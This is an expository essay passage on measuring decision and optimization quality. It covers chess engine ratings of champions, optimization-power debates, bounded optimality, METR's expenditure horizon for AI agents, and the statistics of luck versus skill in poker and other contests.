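Evaluations are in pawns, so a loss of 1 is as bad as giving away a pawn for nothing. Guid and Bratko analysed more than 37,000 positions from 1,397 games in championship matches. They skipped positions that were already clearly won or lost, as well as the openings, which later players had been able to study more thoroughly. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest mean loss at 0.101 pawns, followed by Kramnik at 0.106. Steinitz had the highest at 0.230.

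Capablanca also had the easiest positions. Guid and Bratko measured a position's complexity by how much the program's preferred move changed as it searched deeper. They estimated how each champion would have done with the average mix of simple and complex positions. Kramnik came first on this measure with 0.105, ahead of Capablanca with 0.111.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used a stronger program, Rybka 3, and evaluated all the reasonable moves in each position, not just the best one and the one played. This lets us distinguish a player who overlooked the only good move from one who chose among five nearly equal ones. Regan and Haworth model a player with two numbers, a sensitivity s and a consistency c. If a move is worse than the best one by δ, they calculate:

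y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

The probability of playing that move is then p₀^(1/y), where p₀ is the probability of playing the best move and all the probabilities add to 1. A lower s means the player notices smaller differences. Regan and Haworth estimated both numbers for groups of players with similar Elo ratings.

| Elo rating, games from 2006–2009 | Moves matching the program's first choice | Average error in pawns, after scaling | Sensitivity s |
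|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 | 0.100 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 | 0.143 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 | 0.168 |

Suppose a level position allows only two moves, and one is a tenth of a pawn worse. By Regan and Haworth's numbers, a player rated 2700 chooses the better move 68% of the time, and a player rated 1600 chooses it 63% of the time. If the worse move loses a whole pawn, the figures are 90% and 79%. Large mistakes separate the two players more clearly than small ones, as we would expect from Mennen's argument from estimation errors.

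Regan and Haworth also used move quality to test whether Elo ratings had inflated, which game results alone can't show. Elo ratings depend only on how players do against each other, so a rating of 2500 might have meant something different in the 1970s. They found a sensitivity of 0.091 for players rated 2500 in 1976–1979, 0.092 in 1991–1994 and 0.093 in 2006–2009, and concluded that there had been little or no inflation.

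### How strong the judge has to be

Crafty was weaker than many of the champions it evaluated. In *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006), the computer scientist Søren Riis objected that Guid and Bratko had measured which champion played most like Crafty. Their method would rank Crafty itself first. Riis cited a crushing bishop move by Garry Kasparov that Crafty rated more than two pawns worse than its own choice.

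Guid and Bratko answered with a calculation. Suppose three players find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the program finds it 70% of the time, and there are ten inferior moves in every position. The program gives a player credit when both find the best move or when both make the same mistake. If p is the player's accuracy, q the program's and n the number of inferior moves, the accuracy that the program reports is:

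p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) ÷ n

This gives 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three figures are too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the third player gets no advantage from being only as strong as the program.

The calculation assumes that the players and the program make their mistakes independently, an assumption Riis doubted. If the third player made exactly the same mistakes as the program, the program would choose every move he played, so he would score 100% and rank first despite being the weakest of the three. A weak judge can therefore rank players correctly if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, but not if it makes the same mistakes as one of them.

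Guid and Bratko later tested the ranking at different search depths. ChessBase's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* presents their reasoning that if a ranking stays the same as the program searches deeper, a stronger program would probably not change it much. But *Chess Performance Benchmarking* notes that the champions' ranking did vary with depth, and that the claim that a weak program can rank stronger players needs justification. Slides also titled *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* are more cautious and require the judging program to be 200 to 400 Elo points stronger than the players. Regan and Haworth estimated their own program's strength at about 2650 to 2700, which was too low to meet this requirement for the best players they studied.

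One of Riis's objections would apply even to a perfect judge. If a position is a draw with perfect play, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against a perfect opponent, but some are better against a human because they are harder to answer. Suppose a quiet move leads to a certain draw, worth half a point, while a risky move wins against 60% of opponents and loses against the rest. The risky move is worth 0.6 points on average, but a program that assumes perfect replies would count it as a blunder. If a player knows her opponent well, she has information that the program lacks, just as the insiders in the bet had information that we lacked.

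### What expected payoff leaves out

These chess ratings depend on results in several ways, and we trust the measure of move quality because it predicts results. A program evaluates a move by estimating how well the game will go after it. Guid and Bratko checked Crafty's evaluations against the outcomes of games, and found a correlation of 0.89 between the outcome and the difference in the two players' average errors. Regan and Haworth fitted their model to players grouped by Elo ratings, which come from results. Jean-Marc Alliot later evaluated 26,000 games by world champions with the program Stockfish and used the players' error rates to predict who would beat whom (ChessBase, *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*). His predictions were better than those based on Elo ratings, according to CNRS News' *How should chess players be rated*.

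We also called accepting the bet a bad decision because its expected payoff was −70. If the quality of a decision is just its expected payoff given what the agent knew, the process standard seems to be an outcome standard with the luck removed.

Judging a choice by the agent's own probabilities leaves out how the agent formed them. Suppose someone accepts the bet because she dreamed that it has an even chance of winning. By her own probabilities the bet has an expected payoff of +50, so she chose correctly, as did the lottery buyer who felt certain of winning. She doesn't violate the requirement Muehlhauser started from, that beliefs, values and choices fit together. He quotes two psychologists who point out that even willing a sports team to victory may be consistent with someone's other beliefs, if those include a belief in psychic powers.

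Using the probabilities that her evidence supports brings the expected payoff back to −70, but this doesn't reveal her mistake if a second one cancels it. Suppose she also misreads the prize as 50. She now calculates 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 50 = −25 and declines. Someone who read the terms correctly and did the sum would make a choice with the same expected payoff. If we judge only the choice, we have to rate the two people equally, even though she got both the probability and the prize wrong.

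The difference appears when they face more than one bet. If she reads the prize correctly next time but still trusts her dream, she will accept and lose 70 on average. Judging a policy over many bets would therefore penalize her, and it captures most of what a process-based judge cares about. But we would have to choose the set of bets, which is the same difficulty we had when judging agents by expected payoff over many problems.

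The chess ratings have a similar limitation, because they measure moves and not the thinking behind them. A player who finds the best move through a miscalculation gets full credit. Such accidents should matter little over thousands of moves, but a player who secretly copied the program's choices would get a perfect score without deciding anything. Regan and Haworth hope their model will help to test allegations of collusion, since moves can be too good for the player who supposedly found them. Simon's definition would exclude the cheat, because his moves don't come from his own deliberation.

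Two agents might also make the same choice in every problem on our list, but for different reasons. Suppose one works out the odds of each bet, the other refuses all bets on principle, and every bet they meet is a bad one. Both refuse every bet, so they have the same expected payoff, and the second does less arithmetic. To call the first a better decision maker, we have to count bets that neither will meet, such as one with a 90% chance of winning 100 and a 10% chance of losing 200, which only the first would accept. Otherwise, we have to value good reasons for their own sake, which someone who cares only about payoffs has no need to do.

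## Whether resources and difficulty should be deducted

An agent who refuses all bets on principle can match the expected payoff of one who works out the odds, with less arithmetic. If effort counts, the first agent is the better optimizer. The question of what to deduct also arises when one agent gets a higher payoff than another but had more money, more computing time or an easier problem.

The economist Robin Hanson raised this question in 2008, in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. He wrote that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals, and that it wasn't yet clear what distinguished them from what Yudkowsky was measuring. Suppose two people want the same house by the sea, and only one can afford it. The buyer's result scores many bits against a baseline of what people usually get, even though the buyer only had to sign a contract.

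One reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence. Someone who buys a phone benefits from the work of the engineers who designed it. This explains where the optimization came from, but it is a reason to credit the engineers, not the buyer. But wealth can also come from the owner's own good decisions. If the house buyer built a business from nothing, deducting her wealth would remove most of what she achieved, while if she inherited the money, it would remove something she had no part in. Her bank balance is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to decide how much to deduct.

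An easy environment helps an agent in much the same way, since the taco-seeker who succeeds in Berkeley would fail in the desert. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised that case and also imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press. One produces the best possible world by the agent's own preferences, and the other produces a taco. Yudkowsky's measure gives vastly more credit for pressing the first. The commenter was also reluctant to attribute great optimization power to someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home and does so every evening.

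### Exhaustive search

Exhaustive search, which tries every candidate and keeps the best, is the clearest case of success through resources. Yampolskiy (2011) calls it the simplest algorithm to discover, understand and implement. It finds exact solutions to extremely hard problems, but it is so slow that people rarely consider it usable on large ones.

In 2012, two commenters on *How to measure optimisation power* argued about how exhaustive search should score. One objected that Yudkowsky's measure would give the highest score to a "brain-dead algorithm", because the measure sets no time limit and nothing can beat a search that tries every option. The other replied that the outcome already reflects the resources a search uses. If someone will destroy an AI after a year unless it has produced something, and its exhaustive search takes longer than that, the AI will achieve nothing and score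 0.

The critic answered that we then have to state the limit, because exhaustive search gets one score in ten minutes and another in ten years. The defender agreed that an algorithm has no score on its own, and said that the score belongs to the whole system, meaning the agent, its code, its hardware and the power available to it.

Suppose the program in the critic's example tests a million random candidates a second. The best of n candidates is typically about a one-in-n result, so it scores roughly log₂ n bits. In ten minutes the program tests 600 million candidates and scores about 29 bits. In ten years it tests 315 trillion and scores about 48. Doubling either the time or the speed of the hardware adds one bit, so an owner who can afford a thousand times as much hardware gets about ten more bits from the same program.

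Scoring the whole system is right if we want to know what it will do to the world, or if we are hiring it for a job. But we can't tell from that score whether the program or the hardware is responsible for the result. A later comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* separates the two questions by distinguishing power from effort. Power is what we notice when we live among other minds and care only about their effects. Effort is the resources a search uses, which depend on how the search works.

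### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky responded to Hanson by defining intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, and suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. Hanson objected that simple division makes little sense. He wanted a production function, which economists use to describe how output changes with each input.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that simply dividing optimization power by the resources used was naive. Suppose one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably much better designed.

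Random search shows how large the difference could be. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so a random search that tested one candidate per operation would get about 40 bits from a trillion operations, the same as the first mind. With two trillion operations, it would get only about 41. To reach 80 bits, it would need about 600 billion times as many operations as the second mind used.

Dividing by resources also requires a single unit for all of them, and a program may use processor time, memory and electricity. Market prices provide a common unit, but Yudkowsky complained that this only leaves the valuation to traders, who may be wrong. We also can't infer the right exchange rate from the agent's behaviour. If a program would give up two units of processor time for one unit of memory, memory may be worth twice as much, or the program may be wasting processor time.

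He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks one agent above another only if it does better with the same resources. This would still put human engineers above natural selection. He argued that, given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, engineers would produce far better designs than biology has.

A commenter questioned whether we should ever deduct resources from success at an agent's ultimate goal. Something is a resource only if spending it on one goal makes it unavailable for another. If the payoff already covers everything the agent cares about, any waste has already lowered it, so deducting the waste would count it twice. I think this is a good argument against deducting what an agent spends. It doesn't apply to what an agent starts with, because an heir who wastes half a fortune may still end up with a higher payoff than someone who used a small sum perfectly.

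### Subtraction and satisfiability

Equal resources don't make two results comparable if one problem is harder. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction with Boolean satisfiability. In a Boolean satisfiability problem, we are given an expression that combines variables using "and", "or" and "not", and we have to choose whether each variable is true or false so that the whole expression is true.

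Suppose someone must find the whole number between 0 and 1,048,575 that gives 1,000,000 when added to 300,000. Someone else gets an expression with twenty true-or-false variables, and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations of values makes it true. A random guess has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being right in either problem, so both solutions score 20 bits.

If the subtraction has 100 binary digits and the expression has 100 variables, both solutions score 100 bits. The subtraction is still easy to do by hand. Trying every combination of values for the variables at a million a second could take about 40 quadrillion years, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every expression. The commenter concluded that, by Yudkowsky's measure, a calculator program is as powerful as a machine that could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

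An easier problem can even score more bits than a harder one. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compared two tasks, each to produce ten million binary digits. In one, all neighbouring digits must match, so only a string of all zeros or all ones qualifies, which scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings meet that requirement, so the song scores fewer bits, even though a string of zeros is easier to produce, needing only a few lines of code.

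Yudkowsky replied that the uniform string seems easy only because we see the solution at once, and that a mind that could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed would find the song easier. The reader answered that a test with graded feedback would again make the uniform string much easier, because the searcher could improve it step by step. So the difficulty of a problem depends on the searcher and the feedback it gets.

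Yudkowsky suggested asking how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches the space well. Kosoy's baseline of random programs, which favours short ones, does something similar. Subtraction earns little credit under this baseline because a short program can do it. But a short program can also solve satisfiability problems by trying every combination of values, so solving them would earn little credit too unless we limited how long the baseline programs could run.

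### The best program for a given machine

The bettor who guesses a remote digit of π acts sensibly, because calculating it would cost more than the prize. In 1955, Herbert Simon had asked for a theory of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, turn this into an exact standard. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best one that its machine can run:

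l* = the program l that maximizes V(l, M, E), among all programs that run on M

Here M is the machine, E is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of running the program on that machine in those environments.

Their example is a personal computer playing tournament chess. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them has the highest expected score against a given group of grandmasters. That program is bounded-optimal, although it will miss many good moves.

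Russell and Subramanian apply their standard to an agent's program rather than to each decision, because working out the ideal amount of thought for a decision also takes time. The program has to cope with every decision the agent will face. They don't require it to reason in any particular way, and say that what matters in the first instance is what an agent does. Bounded optimality therefore compares agents by outcomes, while allowing for the limits of the machine.

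Two of the decision procedures in their paper show how much the time limit matters. One takes 5 seconds and finds an action worth 0.5, and the other takes 7 seconds and finds an action worth 0.7. Suppose each belongs to a different agent, and an agent gets 0 if time runs out before its procedure finishes.

| Time limit or cost | Five-second agent | Seven-second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0.5 | 0 |
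| 8 seconds | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Unknown, equally likely to be anything up to 10 seconds | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| No limit, but each second costs 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Both agents earn 0.1 per second of computing, so dividing payoff by computing time would rank them equally. But the five-second agent is clearly better if the time limit is 6 seconds, and the seven-second agent if it is 8.

Someone who judges by rank can accept both results. The score applies to an agent together with its time limit, so changing the limit gives us two new systems to compare.

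The five-second agent leads by 0.5 in one case and trails by only 0.2 in the other, so counting the size of the payoff favours it. But Mennen's reason for counting size was that a large loss reveals a large error of judgement. That reason doesn't apply here, because the seven-second agent's judgement was good and it lost only by being too slow.

To compare expected payoffs, we need to know how common each limit is. If all limits are either 6 or 8 seconds, the five-second agent has the higher expected payoff when more than two sevenths (about 29%) of them are 6 seconds.

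Someone who judges by process needs to know why the seven-second agent was slow. It decided badly if it knew it had six seconds and could have used a quicker procedure, but it did the best it could if its machine could run no other procedure. As with willpower, we have to decide whether the procedure is part of the agent or its circumstances.

A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine. Suppose that, with an 8-second limit, the five-second agent gets 0.5 and its machine can't run anything better, while the other agent gets 0.7 on a machine that could run a program worth 0.9. Only the first agent is bounded-optimal, so ranking the two by payoff reverses their ranking by how well each program uses its machine.

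This standard is hard to apply because we rarely know the best program. Russell and Subramanian admit they can't identify the best chess program for their eight-megabyte computer. They can prove optimality only for simpler cases, such as a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. As with universal intelligence, the result also depends on how much weight each environment gets.

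### Prior knowledge and practice

Two programs that run on the same machine can differ greatly in how much built-in knowledge and training data they received. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that with enough of either, developers can produce skill at any known task. His example is a table that stores good responses to a huge number of situations and handles each new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, the table could master any video game but would barely generalize.

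His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public being allowed to play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalize. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) summarizes this as a ratio:

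Intelligence = speed of acquiring skill ÷ (experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed)

Intelligence is easiest to compare when two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they didn't know in advance. The one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. For other comparisons, the judge has to choose the tasks and decide how much to value skill at each, and Chollet calls these choices subjective.

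Chollet's measure gives odd results if we use it to decide who optimizes better. Of the two people who opened the safe, one was more reliable because she knew the combination, and the measure would count that knowledge against her. Longer study also helps a doctor make better decisions. The measure shows who would learn a new task faster, but a patient usually wants to know who will treat the present illness better. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of it.

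The ratio rewards speed, but Chollet's own definition counts only knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalizing, not computing time. A system that learned from very few examples by testing every possible explanation of them could therefore score highly, however long it took. The definition corrects for practice but doesn't settle the dispute about exhaustive search.

### The expenditure horizon

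In July 2026, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, proposed comparing a human and an AI agent by giving each the same amount of money to spend on improving something. AI agents have tended to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. The agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the human's results catch up with the agent's. Like Hanson's production function, this method measures how results change with spending instead of dividing one total by another.

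METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR interviewed two leading contestants, got estimates from a language model, and concluded that a further 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that work costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

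METR then let six AI models work on the record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. It also recalculated the horizons of the two best models using different estimates of what a human speed-up costs. At its horizon, an agent has achieved the same speed-up as a human would for the same money, so we can work out how large that speed-up was.

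| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speed-up | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

GPT-5.5 comes out ahead if human progress is cheap, and Opus 4.8 if it is expensive. METR describes the order as roughly preserved. The reversal in the first row depends on speed-ups of less than a fifth of a percent, in a contest where timings vary from run to run. The horizons are much less stable than the order. Opus 4.8's horizon grows 120-fold when the assumed human cost grows tenfold.

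METR also had to deal with the kind of prior knowledge that concerned Chollet. It initially started some runs from a record set in November 2024, but the models had apparently memorized improvements that people had made since then. One model's output included a plan to apply "known speedrun improvements". METR excluded these runs from its main results because they would have overstated what the models could discover.

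The estimates still have several weaknesses. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted much of that money. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. The comparison leaves out people who work with AI agents, who might do better than people or agents alone. The horizon exists only if the human eventually catches up. If an agent stayed ahead at every budget, METR would have to compare the returns on spending directly.

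Yudkowsky's objection to market prices also applies to measuring resources in money. If experiments make up 80% of a run's cost and the price of computing halves, the same run becomes 40% cheaper. The agent looks more efficient, although its program and its discoveries are the same.

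## How far results reveal skill when luck is involved

Even if two agents have the same budget and face the same problem, the one with the higher payoff may not be the better optimizer. Suppose two copies of the same program each take a separate gamble with an even chance of 0 or 10. Half the time, one copy gets 10 and the other gets 0. Both chose in the same way and had an expected payoff of 5, so the gap is entirely due to luck.

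If the copies keep repeating the gamble, their totals tend to drift apart while their averages converge. The difference between the totals has a standard deviation of about 71 after 100 gambles and 707 after 10,000, or 0.71 and 0.07 per gamble. We can therefore infer little from a large lead until we know how large a lead luck alone would produce.

### The chance that the weaker agent is ahead

Now suppose one agent really is better. On each trial, its expected payoff is higher by d, and both agents' payoffs have standard deviation σ. All payoffs are independent.

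After n trials, the stronger agent leads by n × d on average. The variance of the lead is the sum of the variances of all 2n payoffs, or 2nσ², so its standard deviation is σ√(2n). By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent payoffs is approximately normally distributed, which gives:

P(weaker agent is ahead) ≈ Φ(−(d ÷ σ) × √(n ÷ 2))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. If the stronger agent's edge is a tenth of a standard deviation (0.1σ) per trial, it leads by 10σ on average after 100 trials, but the standard deviation of that lead is 14.1σ. The weaker agent is ahead whenever the lead falls more than 0.71 standard deviations below its average, which happens 24% of the time.

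| Trials | Edge of 0.05σ | Edge of 0.1σ | Edge of 0.2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 47% | 44% |
| 10 | 46% | 41% | 33% |
| 100 | 36% | 24% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 1.3% | Less than 0.001% |

The better agent's average lead grows in proportion to the number of trials, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. Halving the edge therefore quadruples the number of trials we need. To reduce the weaker agent's chance of finishing ahead to 5%, we need about 540 trials with an edge of 0.1σ and about 2,200 with an edge of 0.05σ.

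We need fewer trials if the agents share their luck, for example by playing the same cards, because shared luck cancels when we subtract one payoff from the other. If shared luck accounts for nine tenths of the variance in their payoffs, the weaker agent is ahead after 100 trials only 1.3% of the time, the same as after 1,000 trials with separate luck.

The normal approximation can be badly wrong when payoffs depend on rare, huge prizes. On Lottery Planet, it would put a ticket buyer's chance of being ahead of a non-buyer after 1,000 draws at 49%, but the true chance is about 0.1%.

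### Looking only at the winner

The formula applies when we choose the two agents before seeing their results. In practice, we often notice an agent because it did best, and this makes luck matter more.

Suppose 1,000 weaker agents have an expected payoff of 0 and 10 stronger agents have an expected payoff of 1, all with a standard deviation of 1. In a single trial, the best payoff averages about 3.2 among the weaker agents and about 2.5 among the stronger ones. The overall winner is a weaker agent about 85% of the time, because there are so many more of them to get lucky.

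Winning is still evidence of skill, since the winner has a 15% chance of being a strong agent when only 1% of all agents are strong. But a payoff has to exceed 5.1 before it is more likely than not to have come from a strong agent. Repetition also helps. If every agent plays ten rounds, the best average is about 1.0 among the weaker agents and 1.5 among the stronger ones.

People seem to make too little allowance for luck. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, report experiments in which people attributed success and failure too strongly to skill or effort.

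The winner's result is even more misleading about skill when some agents take bigger risks. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March, in which firms differ in both the mean and variance of their performance. As the number of competitors grows, the top performer is more likely to be the firm with the highest variance, regardless of its mean.

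For example, suppose payoffs are normally distributed, and 100 cautious agents have an expected payoff of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while 100 reckless agents have an expected payoff of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If we pick one agent of each kind, the cautious one gets the higher payoff 59% of the time. But the highest payoff averages about 3.0 among the cautious agents and 5.0 among the reckless ones. An agent with a payoff of 1 has a 67% chance of being cautious, and so of having the higher expected payoff, while an agent with a payoff of 4 has only a 3% chance.

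Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, similarly argue that when a forecaster correctly predicts an extreme event, it can be a sign of poor judgement. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 new products become hits. Someone who predicts that every product will be a hit gets all 10 right but also raises 990 false alarms. A careful forecaster might predict only 5 of the hits, with 10 false alarms. If we hear only about correctly predicted hits, the first forecaster looks twice as good.

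### When the top performers are not the most skilled

Besides taking risks, an agent can become more exposed to luck when an early success makes later successes more likely, for instance because people buy songs that are already popular. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, studied what we can infer about skill in such cases.

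In one model, agents play 50 rounds, and a success raises the chance of success in the next round. Agents differ in skill, but they differ more in how strongly past success helps them. The agents with the most successes tend to be those that past success helped most. The agents just below them have the highest expected skill, because past success helped them less.

In an extreme example, half of the players are skilled and have a 60% chance of success in each round, while the other half have a 40% chance. Half of each group plays 50 independent rounds. For everyone else, the result of the first round repeats in every later round.

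A player with 35 successes must have played independent rounds, so the odds that this player is skilled are 1.5²⁰ to 1, or more than 3,000 to 1. A player with 50 successes almost certainly won one round and had that result repeated, so the chance that this player is skilled is only 60%. If we don't know who played which version, we should prefer the player with 35 successes over the one with 50.

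The example depends on that ignorance. Among players whose first result repeats, those with 50 successes are more likely to be skilled than those with none. Among the rest, more successes always indicate more skill. Denrell and Liu accept in a later paper, *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, that their 2012 explanation doesn't apply to an industry where everybody knows that success strongly reinforces itself. They also note that top results can mislead when luck is usually small but occasionally enormous, because an extreme result is then probably due to enormous luck.

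Data on pop music fit the model. Liu and Tsay report an analysis of 8,297 acts that appeared on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 averaged no higher than about 40th to 45th with their next single. Acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted rank for their next single. This is indirect evidence about talent, since the next single's rank also measures popularity and may fall because fashions change.

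An experiment with music downloads gives more direct evidence that early luck can last. Salganik and colleagues offered the same 48 songs to eight separate groups and displayed the popular songs prominently. According to *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, a song that independent listeners rated mediocre did well early in one group and became the most popular song there.

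The same paper found a different pattern in film sales. Among action and adventure films, average viewer ratings first rise with sales, then fall, then rise again. Opening in many cinemas keeps even a poor film's sales from being very low. A film with middling sales may therefore be a poor one that opened widely, while a film with lower sales may be a better one that didn't. The best-selling films still have high ratings, so top sales remain a good sign of quality in this case. Dramas, which open in far fewer cinemas, showed no such dip in ratings.

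Repeating trials also helps less when luck carries over from one round to the next. If the first result repeats in every later round, we learn no more from 50 rounds than from one. The table of probabilities above therefore applies only if each trial gives both agents a fresh start. Repeatedly keeping only the agents that do well doesn't always help either. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) describe a simple model in which the average skill of the survivors rises at first but may eventually fall.

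### Skill in the World Series of Poker

American courts have had to decide whether skill or luck dominates in poker, because the answer affects whether the game is legal. In *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, Levitt and Miles (2011) examined the 57 tournaments of the 2010 World Series of Poker. To avoid looking only at winners, they decided in advance which players were skilled. They picked the 720 of 32,496 players who appeared on at least one of six lists, which included magazine rankings for 2009, the top money winners of the 2009 series and everyone who had ever won a World Series event.

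They compared the players' return on investment (prize money minus entry fees, divided by entry fees). The average player lost 7.5% because the organizers keep part of the fees.

| Group | Return in all tournaments | Return without the Main Event |
|---|---|---|
| On at least one list | 30.5% | 9.8% |
| On no list | −15.6% | −13.8% |
| *Bluff* magazine's top 250 | 36.3% | 3.2% |
| Top 250 money winners of 2009 | 8.0% | 6.5% |
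| Past event winners | −14.3% | −16.3% |

The difference between the 720 and everyone else is strong evidence that skill matters. The true difference is probably larger, since the lists will have missed some good players and included some mediocre ones.

Its size is much less certain. The Main Event, whose winner got nearly $9 million, accounts for almost three quarters of the 720 players' profit. Without that tournament, *Bluff*'s list falls from first to fifth among the six lists ranked by return. Past winners of an event, who had the most impressive single results, did only slightly better than players on no list.

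In a single tournament, the more skilled player often loses. Levitt and Miles compared every skilled player with every other player in the same tournament, leaving out pairs in which neither won any money. The skilled player finished higher 54.9% of the time. For comparison, baseball teams that made the playoffs in one season won 55.7% of their games the next season against teams that hadn't. If two players met in all 57 tournaments and the stronger one had a 54.9% chance of finishing higher each time, the weaker one would have about a 23% chance of finishing higher in most of them.

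An earlier study by Rachel Croson and colleagues had data only on players who finished in the top 18. According to *Beyond Chance* (2015), the study found that past finishes predicted later ones and that poker players differed in skill about as much as golfers did. Levitt and Miles object that players who take more risks go out early more often but have more chips when they survive. A study of only top finishers leaves out the early exits, so it makes these players look better than they are, like the reckless agents in the earlier example.

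### Subtracting luck from poker results

Researchers face the same problem when they test poker programs against people. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports that the result was on the edge of statistical significance.

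We can check this with their figures for matches between programs, in which the result of one hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. If the same was true of Claudico's match, the average over 80,000 hands had a standard deviation of about 4.7 big blinds per 100 hands, roughly half of Claudico's loss. With an edge of 9 big blinds per 100 hands, the weaker player is ahead 47% of the time after 100 hands, 25% after 10,000 and 1.5% after 100,000. With an edge of 3, the weaker player is ahead 24% of the time even after 100,000 hands. This calculation is consistent with the claim in *Playing in the dark* that luck swamps skill below roughly 100,000 hands, though the essay gives no source for it.

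Playing more hands against people takes time and money. The evaluation of a later program, Libratus, took four professionals 20 days and had a $200,000 prize pool, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). Burch and colleagues instead developed AIVAT, a method that estimates how lucky a player was in each hand and subtracts that luck from the result.

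Suppose a program is equally likely to get a good card or a bad one. It wins 8 chips on average with the good card and loses 6 with the bad one, so its expected result is +1 chip. We don't know these averages, but we estimate that the good card is worth +6 chips and the bad one −4.

Before the deal, the program's estimated value is the average of +6 and −4, which is +1. If it gets the good card, its estimated value rises by 5, so we subtract 5 chips from the result as luck. If it gets the bad card, we add 5.

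| Card | Average result | Estimated value | Correction | Average corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +8 | +6 | −5 | +3 |
| Bad | −6 | −4 | +5 | −1 |
| Average of both | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The corrected results differ by only 4 chips instead of 14, but their average is still +1. The correction for an outcome o is:

Correction = Σ P(a) × u(a) − u(o)

Here a is any outcome that could have happened, P is its known probability and u is our estimate of its value. The sum is the average of u over the possible outcomes. The u(o) that we subtract has the same average, so the correction is 0 on average.

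The correction leaves the average result unchanged even if the estimates are wrong, as long as we set them without looking at what happened and know the true probabilities. If we had swapped the values and rated the good card −6 and the bad one +8, the corrections would be +7 and −7. The corrected results would be +15 and −13, which are twice as far apart as the originals but still average +1. Accurate estimates of +8 and −6 would make both corrected results +1, completely removing the luck of the card.

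AIVAT applies such a correction to every card dealt in a hand and to the program's own random choices. A good poker player has to bluff unpredictably. If we know that a program bluffs in a certain position a third of the time, we can treat its decision like the deal of a card with known probabilities. We can't do this for human players because we don't know their probabilities.

Finally, AIVAT replaces the result with an average over the cards the program might have held. Suppose a program lost 5 chips with a queen but was equally likely to have held an ace, played the same way and won 5. Its opponent couldn't see the card and would have acted the same way, so AIVAT uses the average of −5 and +5, which is 0. This average also has the correct expected value. Every correction averages 0, so their sum does too, and the final score has the same expected value as the number of chips won.

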